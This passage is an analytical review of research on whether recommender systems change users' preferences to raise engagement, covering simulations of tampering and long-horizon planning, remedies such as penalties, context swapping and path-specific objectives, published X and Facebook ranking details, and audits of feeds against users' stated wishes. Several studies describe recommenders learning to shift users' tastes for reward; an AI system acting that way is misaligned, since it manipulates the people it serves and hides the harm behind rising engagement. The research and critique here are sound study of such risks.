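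How much tampering increased the recommender's rewards is less clear. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the policy with a simple baseline, which earned similar rewards. The baseline recommends at random for the first ten rounds and then sticks with whichever source has done best. They find the result alarming because training repeatedly settled on the tampering policy, even though a policy with no plan to tamper did about as well. The result could also mean that planned tampering gained the recommender very little, but the baseline is a poor measure of how much influence raised rewards, because it also benefits from influence. About three of its ten random recommendations to a left-wing user are right-wing articles, and each makes the user keener. A fairer comparison would be a policy that never shows partisan users articles from the other side.

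The second phase also depends entirely on the built-in rule. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reran an echo-chamber simulation in which language models play the users. Exposure to opposing views strongly reduced polarisation compared with exposure to similar views. A recommender trained on users like these would have no reason to show left-wing users right-wing articles to make them keener. Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment is therefore better evidence that a recommender can find a way to influence users than evidence about which way works on people.

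### A long-horizon system against a myopic one

Carroll and colleagues' simulation allows the most direct comparison of long-horizon and myopic recommenders, because they trained both by the same method on the same users. Tastes and items are directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user whose taste points the same way, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Users start with tastes around 130°. Their choices follow value much more closely when their tastes are at 270° (β = 4) than at 80° (β = 1), so users near 270° yield the most reward for the recommender, although 270° is further from the starting tastes than 80° is.

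The rule for how tastes change comes from an economic theory in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient to have. Simulated users expect future slates to exaggerate the current one. If a slate is 60% one type of item and 40% another, they expect future slates to be 77% and 23%. They then lean towards tastes that those slates would satisfy, while giving most weight to their current tastes.

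The long-horizon system moved users away from their starting tastes and gathered them in one region of the circle. The myopic system pushed them the same way, but much less. The long-horizon system scored higher on engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, measured as the total value of the items users picked according to their tastes at the time. When Carroll and colleagues valued the same picks by the tastes users had at the start, the long-horizon system's score fell to −0.08, about zero, and the myopic system's fell to 1.99.

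| System | Value by current tastes (engagement) | Value by initial tastes | Value by "natural" tastes | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The two unpenalised systems differ only in how far ahead they count rewards, so the extra shift under the long-horizon system comes from planning. The myopic system's smaller shift is drift that can happen without an incentive. An operator who looked only at engagement would see a 31% improvement and no sign of a problem.

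### What would have happened anyway

The third measure in the table uses the other baseline mentioned earlier, the tastes users develop under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues call these changes in taste *natural preference shifts*. The random feed stands in for an ideal nobody can observe, a person who can see the whole catalogue and fully controls how their tastes develop.

The random feed is a disputable baseline. In the simulation, it also moved users, mostly towards the less profitable of the two favoured regions. The researchers' rule produced this movement just as it did the movement under the other feeds, and nothing in the model makes it better for the users. On a real platform, a random selection would reflect what creators upload, and creators upload what earlier recommenders have rewarded. People without a recommender also would not spend their time watching random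 videos. They might search, ask friends or go out.

The baseline also doesn't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. The teenager who took up chess might never have seen enough of it in a random feed to start liking it, so his new hobby would count as a departure even if he is glad of it. *Constructive Alignment* adds that the appropriate baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, which suggests that no single baseline suits all users.

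Carroll and colleagues treat natural shifts as ones that designers can more or less trust, without presenting them as good. Larger departures call for a closer look, and they accept that the method will flag some harmless recommenders. This defence works well when people review what the measure flags. It is weaker when the measure becomes part of the training objective, because training then penalizes every departure without anyone checking whether the user welcomed it.

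### Penalising the shift

Carroll and colleagues trained new systems to maximise the equally weighted sum of all three values in the table. The penalised long-horizon system scored 16.05 on this sum, against 6.33 for the unpenalised one, and its users stayed much closer to both their initial and "natural" tastes.

A system trained on the combined score should do better on it, so the effect of the penalty on engagement is more informative. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but it is 30% and leaves engagement below that of the ordinary myopic system. A company that cares only about engagement would therefore do better to give up planning than to plan with this penalty. The penalised system's picks also scored higher by users' initial tastes (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28).

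These systems trained directly on the simulated users, whose rules the researchers knew. A real operator would first have to learn a model of its users from records. Carroll and colleagues tried this with 10,000 recorded sessions of ten rounds each. They used 7,500 to train a model that predicts how tastes will develop and the rest to check it. The records contained only slates and picks, and the researchers supplied the rule linking tastes to picks. The penalty still worked when the recommender trained on this model. When tested on the original simulated users, the penalised system had a combined score of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36.

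The model was less reliable as a warning. It estimated that the original long-horizon system would score 2.05 by "natural" tastes, but the true score was −1.09. It still ranked that system below the penalised one, so an operator comparing the two would have chosen correctly. An operator checking only the original system, however, would have seen nothing worrying. The recorded sessions also contained a lot of random content, which helps a model learn how people respond to unfamiliar items. A platform that mostly shows people what it expects them to click would have less of this data.

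### Removing the incentive

Designers can also try to stop a system from gaining by change, rather than penalising the change itself. Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which moves each recommender to a different group of users after every round. If one recommender gives up clicks now to make its users keener, another gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the one that gave up the clicks. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. However, in one setting with ten systems and replacement after every round, the systems still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

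In the news service, context swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed under population-based training. The groups of users start out identical but grow apart, so swapping moves a recommender between audiences that need different recommendations. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the test in the same environment over 2,000 rounds. At first, swapping slowed learning and users changed less, so a shorter experiment might have made it look successful. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users ended up changing more.

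Their own remedy uses the causal diagrams described earlier. Designers mark part of the world as *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. They then reward the system only for effects that do not pass through that part. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream. The long way round earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary system pushes them in and takes the short way. A system with a *path-specific objective* calculates its reward as if the person would stay put whatever it did, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way, because it still responds to changes that it had no reason to cause.

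In the news service, Farquhar and colleagues marked users' interests as delicate but left the recommender free to win loyal users through good service. When they selected which recommenders to copy, they calculated accuracy as if users' interests had stayed the same, had changed as they would under a random recommender, or had followed a simple rule of natural change. All three versions slowed the change in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time.

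Users still changed, however. Even a random recommender changed them somewhat, since any exposure raises interest in this environment, and accurate ones changed them more because they showed the same topics more often. The remedy therefore addresses only the changes a recommender pursues because they are rewarded, not other changes in preferences. Farquhar and colleagues say that it makes a system safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already think for themselves amid influences from many directions. But they also say this could fail if the content that most interests someone also happens to radicalise them.

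Path-specific objectives also require a forecast of how users would have developed otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues could calculate one because they had the simulator. They note that beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method needs. An operator would have to rely on assumptions or on a learned model of its users, and the results of Carroll and colleagues show that such a model can be wrong about the systems that change people most.

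### Loops fitted to real records

More recent simulations draw more on actual behaviour. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) simulates users who can like, dislike or ignore a post. Their opinion affects how long they watch, which in turn affects how far the post moves their opinion. Other researchers start from people's real purchase or listening histories.

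In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated two years of choices using the purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They kept the number of choices per person per day the same as in the real data and retrained the recommender regularly. They tested eight standard recommenders, which learn to predict choices and do not plan. An *adoption rate* sets how often the simulated people pick from the recommender's top twenty items. Otherwise they pick from their own list of 40% generally popular items, 40% items from their own past and 20% unfamiliar ones.

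At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who followed recommendations more often had more varied listening. On Amazon the effect on variety was mild, but purchases became concentrated on fewer products. The Gini coefficient for products is 0 when all sell equally and close to 1 when a few account for nearly all sales. With one recommender, it was 0.71 if nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 if everybody always did. Over time, though, each person's consumption became less varied on both services and with all the recommenders. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

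Variety fell at every adoption rate tested, including zero, at which people never follow a recommendation, so it is hard to blame the recommender for the fall. Something else in the model must be able to narrow consumption, probably the rule that fills 80% of people's own lists with popular items and things they have had before. The model also has no separate variable for taste that a recommendation could alter, so it cannot show changes in preferences. It can only show changes in what people consume, which might come from changed circumstances.

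*EchoTrace* (2026) relies more on real user records. In each period, it adds to a user's history a fixed fraction of the items a language model recommends, and takes the rest from what that user really did. This preserves people's real level of activity, but they made their real choices without seeing those recommendations, so the choices cannot show whether the recommendations would have changed anyone's mind.

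### Users played by language models

If a language model plays the user, researchers no longer need to write an equation for how tastes change. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this method to simulate 5,000 buyers of office products and 20,000 buyers of toys and games. A language model wrote a first-person profile for each buyer from real Amazon purchases. In each of 15 cycles, every buyer had to pick one item from a list, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on all the picks.

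The researchers compared two traditional recommenders with two *generative* ones, which produce an item as a sequence of codes instead of scoring the items in a fixed list. The generative recommenders generally kept the range of items recommended to each buyer broader, and different buyers' recommendations became similar more slowly. Larger generative models also preserved access to niche products better. The feedback loop still narrowed the range of codes the generative models produced. These measures concern what the recommenders showed, which can narrow without any change in what buyers want.

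The buyers' tastes could change in this simulation, but the researchers still decided how. At regular intervals, the language model reviewed a buyer's picks and rewrote the buyer's profile, with instructions to stay close to the original. Stricter instructions would presumably have kept the buyers' tastes more stable. The rule for how people change is no longer an equation but a product of the instructions and the language model's training, which makes it harder to inspect.

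Work on simulated social networks shows how much such choices matter. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that simulated users often drift towards consensus when the models have had the usual training to be helpful and harmless, whereas real platforms are known for conflict. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) traces polarisation in such simulations to how researchers write the users' personas. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tests whether echo chambers depend on technical settings such as feed size and the length of users' memory. Its 100 simulated users discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI. The researchers set the users' opinions in advance and the users cannot change them, so any echo chamber comes from who sees and answers whom.

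Developers also use simulated users to train recommenders, and what those users can do limits what a recommender can learn. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) trains a long-horizon system on users built from recorded behaviour, who respond to items and leave if the service does not keep their interest. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) rewards a system according to a model's prediction of how users would engage. Its recommendation task is to pick a user's preferred item from a set of candidates, so one pick cannot affect the next. A recommender can learn to change its users' tastes only if the simulated tastes respond to what it shows. If they stay fixed, the incentive to change them does not appear during simulated training, but it could appear once the operator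 continues training on live users.

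## What deployed recommenders are built to maximise

A deployed recommender can be rewarded for changing its users only if the delayed effects of its choices count in its favour. They can count when the system is trained to maximise long-term outcomes, or when engineers choose between versions of a system by how users behave weeks later. Companies have published a fair amount about what they train their systems to maximise and much less about how they choose between versions.

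### What the large platforms score

Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the main objectives of the large platforms, as far as outsiders know them. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. It now ranks them by expected watch time, so a video that someone abandons after a minute counts for one minute. In 2018, Facebook introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of predicted responses such as likes and comments, adjusted for how close the user is to the poster.

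Facebook's stated aim was to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and the media. Narayanan pieced the formula together partly from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. He thinks the engineers added the adjustment for closeness to protect users' long-term satisfaction, which the algorithm cannot measure, even if that reduced engagement somewhat in the short term. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation or other harmful material, and posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach. This is evidence that Facebook misread what users wanted, since a comment raised the score whether it was friendly or hostile. Nothing in Narayanan's account suggests that Facebook set out to change anyone's tastes.

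### The formula at Twitter and X

In March 2023 Twitter, as X was then called, became the first major platform to publish its ranking formula, a weighted sum of predictions for ten kinds of engagement. Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists weights of 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Narayanan points out in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that the formula was not in the code. Twitter kept the weights separately because it adjusted them so often, so it had to publish them separately too.

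X released new code in January 2026 and its working weights in August. In *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, Hutchinson (2026) relays the main positive weights from a Business Insider report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, covers the weight on reports of abuse. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of Claude, gives weights from a release after 24 November.

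| Predicted response | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post in a private message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

An ordinary reply had a weight of 5 in August, down from 13.5. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action. Some people divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the ranking at all.

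Twitter's 2023 formula left out the time users spent on a post. Narayanan approved, because rewarding it promotes trashy material that people stare at but would never share. The August 2026 formula adds 0.004 for each second the model predicts a user will spend on a post, and 0.5 multiplied by the predicted probability of a like. If the model predicts a 1% chance of a like and five seconds of viewing, the like adds 0.005 and the viewing adds 0.02, unless the system rescales its predictions first.

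Li and Gao argue that adding responses together matters more than the exact weights, because a sum lets any response substitute for any other. With the August weights, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.06 on those two terms, the same as a post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. In their simulation, calibrated on tweets about the 2024 US election, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of unreliable sources relative to reliable ones. Holding back posts predicted to draw few replies or quotes reduced that relative exposure considerably, without reducing engagement. However, they count every reply as thoughtful, even those written in anger.

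### How far ahead the score looks

X's score covers only one viewer's response to one post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds that candidate posts cannot affect one another's scores.

The weight on follows is a partial exception. X values a follow mostly for the posts the user will see afterwards, so including it builds a guess about the future into a myopic score. A system built to maximise follows has an incentive to change a user's circumstances, as the running club's members did for the woman who followed them, but no direct incentive to change the user's tastes.

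Newer models have not changed this. X says its predictions come from a transformer based on Grok, the company's language model, and Li and Gao note that the 2026 system still adds weighted predictions together. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Meta is also merging language models with its recommenders. A language model may predict a user's next response more accurately, but the horizon depends on what the company trains and tunes it to maximise.

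### What the code leaves out

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X released in 2025. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to what produced it. At 13 points, code that actually runs depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that remove posts and rank the rest were among the hardest to inspect. Bekavac and Mayer also warn that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

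The August 2026 release filled some of these gaps. In a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said that people outside the company could now run the ranker themselves. Researchers could use it to see whether users with certain histories get higher predicted engagement. They still couldn't tell whether those histories made users more inclined to engage or came from users who already were.

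X's public code leaves out some settings. X now labels posts that fish for replies and, according to its notes, does not count predicted replies towards their scores. Mick found that one switch for this rule was missing from the public code, so he could not confirm that the rule was active. If it is, it corrects a flaw in the scoring, because a reply to bait is poor evidence that someone valued the post.

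The weight on "not interested" changed four times between August and the release Mick describes, from −43.2 to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two changes each made the penalty exactly 10% larger. Such regular steps suggest that someone was adjusting the weight and watching the results, but we can't tell from the weights alone which results X was watching.

### Reinforcement learning in Facebook's notifications

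*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a production system at Facebook that does account for the later effects of its choices. The system is a reinforcement learning platform, which the company has used to decide which notifications to send to people's phones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls *Horizon* the clearest public account of how such a system works.

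Facebook previously scored each notification with a weighted sum of predicted responses, much as a feed scores posts. Gauci and colleagues say Facebook replaced this score because some effects of a notification appear long after the decision to send it, and because the score ignored what the person would have done without the notification. Someone who opens the app every evening may click on a notification at six, but Facebook gains little by sending it.

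The new system estimates the long-run total reward, written *Q*, for sending a notification and for dropping it. Interactions and activity on Facebook earn reward, and each notification sent incurs a penalty. The system then converts the difference between the two estimates to a number between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold:

send if 1 / (1 + exp(−(*Q*(send) − *Q*(drop)))) ≥ threshold

Suppose the threshold is 0.55. If *Q* is 2.3 for sending and 2.0 for dropping, the formula gives 0.57 and the system sends the notification. If *Q* for dropping is 2.2 instead, the formula gives 0.52 and the system drops the notification, even though sending still has a slightly higher *Q*.

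Facebook retrained the model every day on tens of millions of records. In a live test, it performed as well as the old system at first, then outperformed it as it learned from the results of its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions but give no figure. The company adjusted the threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to the old level, so the gain probably did not come from sending more notifications.

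A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages learned from several weeks of data and improved daily, weekly and monthly activity without lowering the quality of notifications. Gauci and colleagues explain that it could identify managers who intended to stay active in the long run if notifications helped them. If they are right, the system found people who already wanted to be active and did not need to change anyone's ends.

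The two systems show that Facebook used long-horizon training on real people and found it worth deploying. They are weaker evidence about planning than they appear, because the new phone-notification system differed from the old one in its reward and in comparing sending a notification with dropping it, as well as in looking ahead. Gauci and colleagues did not compare it with a myopic system that had the same reward, so the improvement could come from any of these changes.

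### An engineering test for an incentive

Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. Engineers train a model of how the recorded situation changes after each action. They then look for a feature of the situation that depends on the system's actions and also predicts its reward. If they find none, looking ahead has no benefit, and the system only needs to estimate the immediate reward from each action.

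These two causal links make up an incentive to control something. Safety researchers treat them as a hazard when the links run through a user's opinions. The engineers take finding them in a recorded feature as a sign that reinforcement learning might be worth the trouble.

The feature could be something unrelated to taste, such as the number of notifications a person has had this week. Sending another raises the number, and people who have had too many may stop responding. A long-horizon system would then learn to hold some back, which changes a person's circumstances and may well be welcome. If the feature were instead a record of topics the person has clicked on, the same method could learn to build an interest because doing so increases its long-term reward. Gauci and colleagues mention hundreds of features in the system for page managers but do not list them.

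### Selection through A/B tests

In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a system to two random groups of users and compares the results. Suppose it tests two myopic rankers that differ only in their weight on replies. After three months, users of one version click an average of 103 times a month and users of the other 100 times. The company launches the version with more clicks and starts its next test from there. It has then selected for clicks three months later, even though both rankers optimise only for the next response.

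Each launch resembles the copying step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where selection revealed an incentive that ordinary training had hidden. A version may win because it serves people's existing tastes better, helps them find accounts they like, or makes them more interested in something the platform has plenty of. A test that counts only clicks or return visits rewards all three alike, so a company could select for changed preferences without anyone noticing.

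The comparison with simulations is limited because engineers usually have a reason for the variants they try and can reject a winning variant that looks harmful. They also launch far fewer versions than a simulation can copy in an afternoon.

A two-day test will miss slow changes in taste, and repeatedly moving people between versions will make those changes harder to detect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a mechanism in X's code that assigns each combination of post and viewer to a fixed group, so that X can withhold some combinations as an experiment. By default it withholds none. Such an experiment could measure the effect of withholding particular posts, but nearly everyone would see a mixture of posts from the same feed. A company would have to keep the same people on the same version for months to learn how a whole feed affects them over that time.

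### Noise and present tastes

Even if a sufficiently capable system would do what Russell describes, current ones may not. Making people more predictable is hard. The gain from doing so could be hard to detect amid the variation in human behaviour, and it could be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. Introducing someone to a new channel may also lead to many more clicks without changing what they want.

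Noise is a smaller obstacle to A/B tests than to a system that learns the effect of each item. Suppose monthly clicks vary between people with a standard deviation of 100. A common rule of thumb is that a difference should be at least twice its standard error to be distinguished from chance. Detecting a difference of 3 clicks a month between two versions then takes about 9,000 users on each, and large platforms have far more. If seeing one particular video changes a person's later clicks by 0.1 a month, detecting that change takes about 8 million people who saw the video and 8 million similar people who did not. A model can make the task easier by pooling many similar videos, but it still has to separate their effect from that of everything else people watched that month.

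A recommender can sometimes serve a user's present tastes while changing them. Many posts have nearly equal scores, so the system can choose the one with the better long-run effect and lose almost no clicks. There is more reason to doubt that a system would give up many clicks now for a later gain it has had little chance to observe, for example by showing weeks of celebrity feuds to a gardener who skips most of them.

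Facebook's notifications show that a production system can find delayed effects in noisy records and use them. But those effects may have been fatigue, habit or a better choice of whom to notify, so they do not clarify the distinction between preferences and circumstances. On this evidence, planned changes to a user's tastes for the sake of later engagement are unlikely to be common in feeds that rank by weighted predictions. Gradual changes in taste that happen to win A/B tests are more plausible, because they require no planning by the system and lose few clicks in the short term.

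### What disclosure could settle

European law may make more of the relevant records available. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. Regulators can require them to explain the system's design and logic, and approved researchers can request non-public data. Bekavac and Mayer think this access may extend to recommender code. The European Commission has also opened a formal investigation into the risks of X's use of Grok in the EU.

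A list of the weights a recommender gives to different behaviours would help researchers judge whether it misreads what users value, because it would show which behaviours the company treats as signs of value. To judge whether a recommender changes what users want because doing so improves its measured results, researchers would need to know how heavily any long-horizon system discounts later rewards, how long A/B tests last and which measure decides the winner. Those facts could establish that the incentive exists and that training or selection could act on it, but not that a system had exploited it.

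To establish that, someone would have to check whether the system would recommend the same things if changing people's tastes brought it no reward. Outside a simulation, a company would have to approximate this comparison with live users. It could, for example, train otherwise identical systems with different time horizons, keep separate groups of people on each for months, and measure their tastes before and after with the same set of options.

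## Audits of whether feeds show what users say they want

Misreading, the claim that recommender systems cater to behaviour users do not endorse, is the easiest of the four claims for outsiders to test. Researchers can record what a feed shows people and ask the same people what they want to see, without needing the platform's code or A/B tests.

### Why longer sessions can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a company running a feed could misread its users even if it wanted only to make them happy. They compare the company to a party host. A guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope someone will move the bowl out of reach. A host who looks only at how much people eat will refill the bowl either way.

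Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability *p*, and the user then carries on without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to leave. The considered self came for a reason, which still holds after each item with probability *q*. Items are worth *v* on average while it holds and nothing afterwards. For each item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever they could be doing instead.

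A visit therefore has two parts. The considered self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. The user then stays on impulse alone for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items and loses *W* on each. Adding the parts gives

average length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so interest lasts ten items and yields 5 in total. The table shows what happens as the content gets harder to stop viewing.

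| Chance of continuing on impulse (*p*) | Average length (items) | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Sessions are longest, at 15 items, when *p* is five sixths, but the visit is then worth nothing to the user. If *p* is any higher, the considered self expects a loss and never opens the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest sessions always have zero value when only *p* changes. Engineers who tracked session length as *p* rose would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit.

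They also cannot infer from session length why a session got longer. A 13-item visit is worth 2 if the three extra items come from impulse, but 6.5 if the user's interest lasts for 13 items. Impulsive appeal is not always bad, either. If items that are harder to put down are also more enjoyable, and *v* rises steadily from 1.5 to 1.9 as *p* goes from 0 to 1, the value of a visit rises from 5 at *p* = 0 to 6 at *p* = 0.5, then falls.

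The user's preferences never change in this model, and neither did those of the man who stayed up watching street fights. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the considered self's preferences are the real ones.

### Twitter users rate their own tweets

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 test with 806 US Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the top tweets from each person's personalised timeline and covered the page so that they could not read the tweets yet. At the same moment, the researchers collected the newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about the first ten tweets from each set, mixed together in random order.

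People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed might reflect only their taste for angry accounts. Comparing the ranked timeline with the chronological one, which serves as the baseline, shows what the ranking adds to those choices.

For each tweet, participants judged the author's emotions and reported their own. If they considered the tweet political, they also rated its leaning, judged whether its author expressed *out-group animosity* (hostility towards the other political side), and reported how it made them feel about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the engagement timeline and the chronological one in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings normally vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.24 standard deviations would move a tweet from the middle to above about 59% of tweets.

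| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Partisanship | – | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | – | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The last row shows whether the algorithm misread what users wanted, and the result is mixed. Across all tweets, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the newest tweets. That is little improvement for a large prediction system, but it is not a general failure. On politics, the algorithm did worse than the unranked timeline.

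People nevertheless use ranked feeds more. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports that Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological timeline for a long period, and that by November 2021 this group was seeing about 38% fewer tweets a day. It also reports that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram when Meta tested partly chronological feeds in 2020. The two-selves model predicts this combination of more use and less satisfaction when content gets harder to put down. But the audit did not measure impulse, and people may have stayed longer for the non-political tweets.

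Milli and colleagues found that the engagement timeline made readers a little happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for whether people come back. They also had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets, in case readers' politics had biased their judgements of authors, and the results were similar. The participants were younger than Twitter's US users in a national election survey and more often Democrats (56% against 43%), so the exact figures may not hold for the whole platform.

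### A timeline rebuilt from users' answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build the timeline that users seemed to want. Each of a user's roughly twenty tweets scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new timeline, with ties broken at random.

Tweets in the new timeline expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in the engagement timeline, and readers' own feelings differed in the same way. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile. But partisanship fell almost entirely because the new timeline removed tweets by the other side, and hostility fell almost entirely because it removed attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The two timelines did not differ significantly in how their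 tweets made readers feel about either side.

A feed that follows what people say they want could therefore show them more agreement and less criticism of their own side. Milli and colleagues contrast this with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced how much people saw from their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own political side in a feed after reflection, but favour their own race or religion more by reflex. If so, a system that corrected every impulsive choice would leave political bias in place.

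The pool of tweets limits what this exercise can show. The engagement algorithm had selected about half of them, and the pool may have included few civil tweets from the other side. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without out-group animosity. This greatly reduced hostile content without adding tweets from the reader's own side. It did not lower readers' ratings of the selected tweets, because it only chose among tweets they had scored equally.

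### X's ranking and its users' values

A newer audit compares feeds with people's general values. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, *PNAS*, August 2026) uses data from September and October 2024 on 715 US users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The researchers compared participants' own values with those expressed in posts, using a standard list of 19 values, including caring, tradition and security. A language model labelled the values in posts from the accounts participants followed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects.

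The algorithm favoured posts that expressed rule-following, security and tradition. It held back posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for other people or for nature.

Epstein and colleagues compared these patterns with users' values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation between people's own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30. Between their own values and those the algorithm favoured, it was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. In both samples, X's ranking tended to favour values that Democrats ranked lower, and it had little relation to Republicans' values.

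The estimates of what the algorithm favoured come from a regression that pools users, so they describe a general tendency that happens to suit some people's values better than others'. They do not mean that the algorithm worked out what each person dislikes and served it to them. The estimates also cover only posts from followed accounts, which can be a minority of the feed. In a July 2026 count, the blog post *Twitter Thoughts For You* found that people the user followed supplied 37% of the first 300 items, up from 27%.

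Values are also an indirect guide to what someone wants to read. A nurse who cares about other people above all may want to know about a politician's plan to close her hospital, even though posts defending the plan express none of her values. Milli and colleagues asked users about each tweet directly, so their audit is the better test of whether a feed misjudges what users want.

Epstein and colleagues found that the values in posts participants liked or reposted tended to match their own, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but the formula Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A user who argues with posts she dislikes could therefore cause the system to show her more of them.

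This explanation is plausible, but the study's evidence for it is thin. The records of individual behaviour cover 149 people and 961 engagements, of which about 65 (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the paper, reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper, most engagement consisted of likes and reposts, which users were more likely to give to content they agreed with.

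X did not respond to a request for comment, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* also reported no formal response. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote on X on 18 August that the finding "is no longer true". He said that the system's prediction of replies had contributed most to ragebait (posts written to provoke anger), and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He added that in July X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

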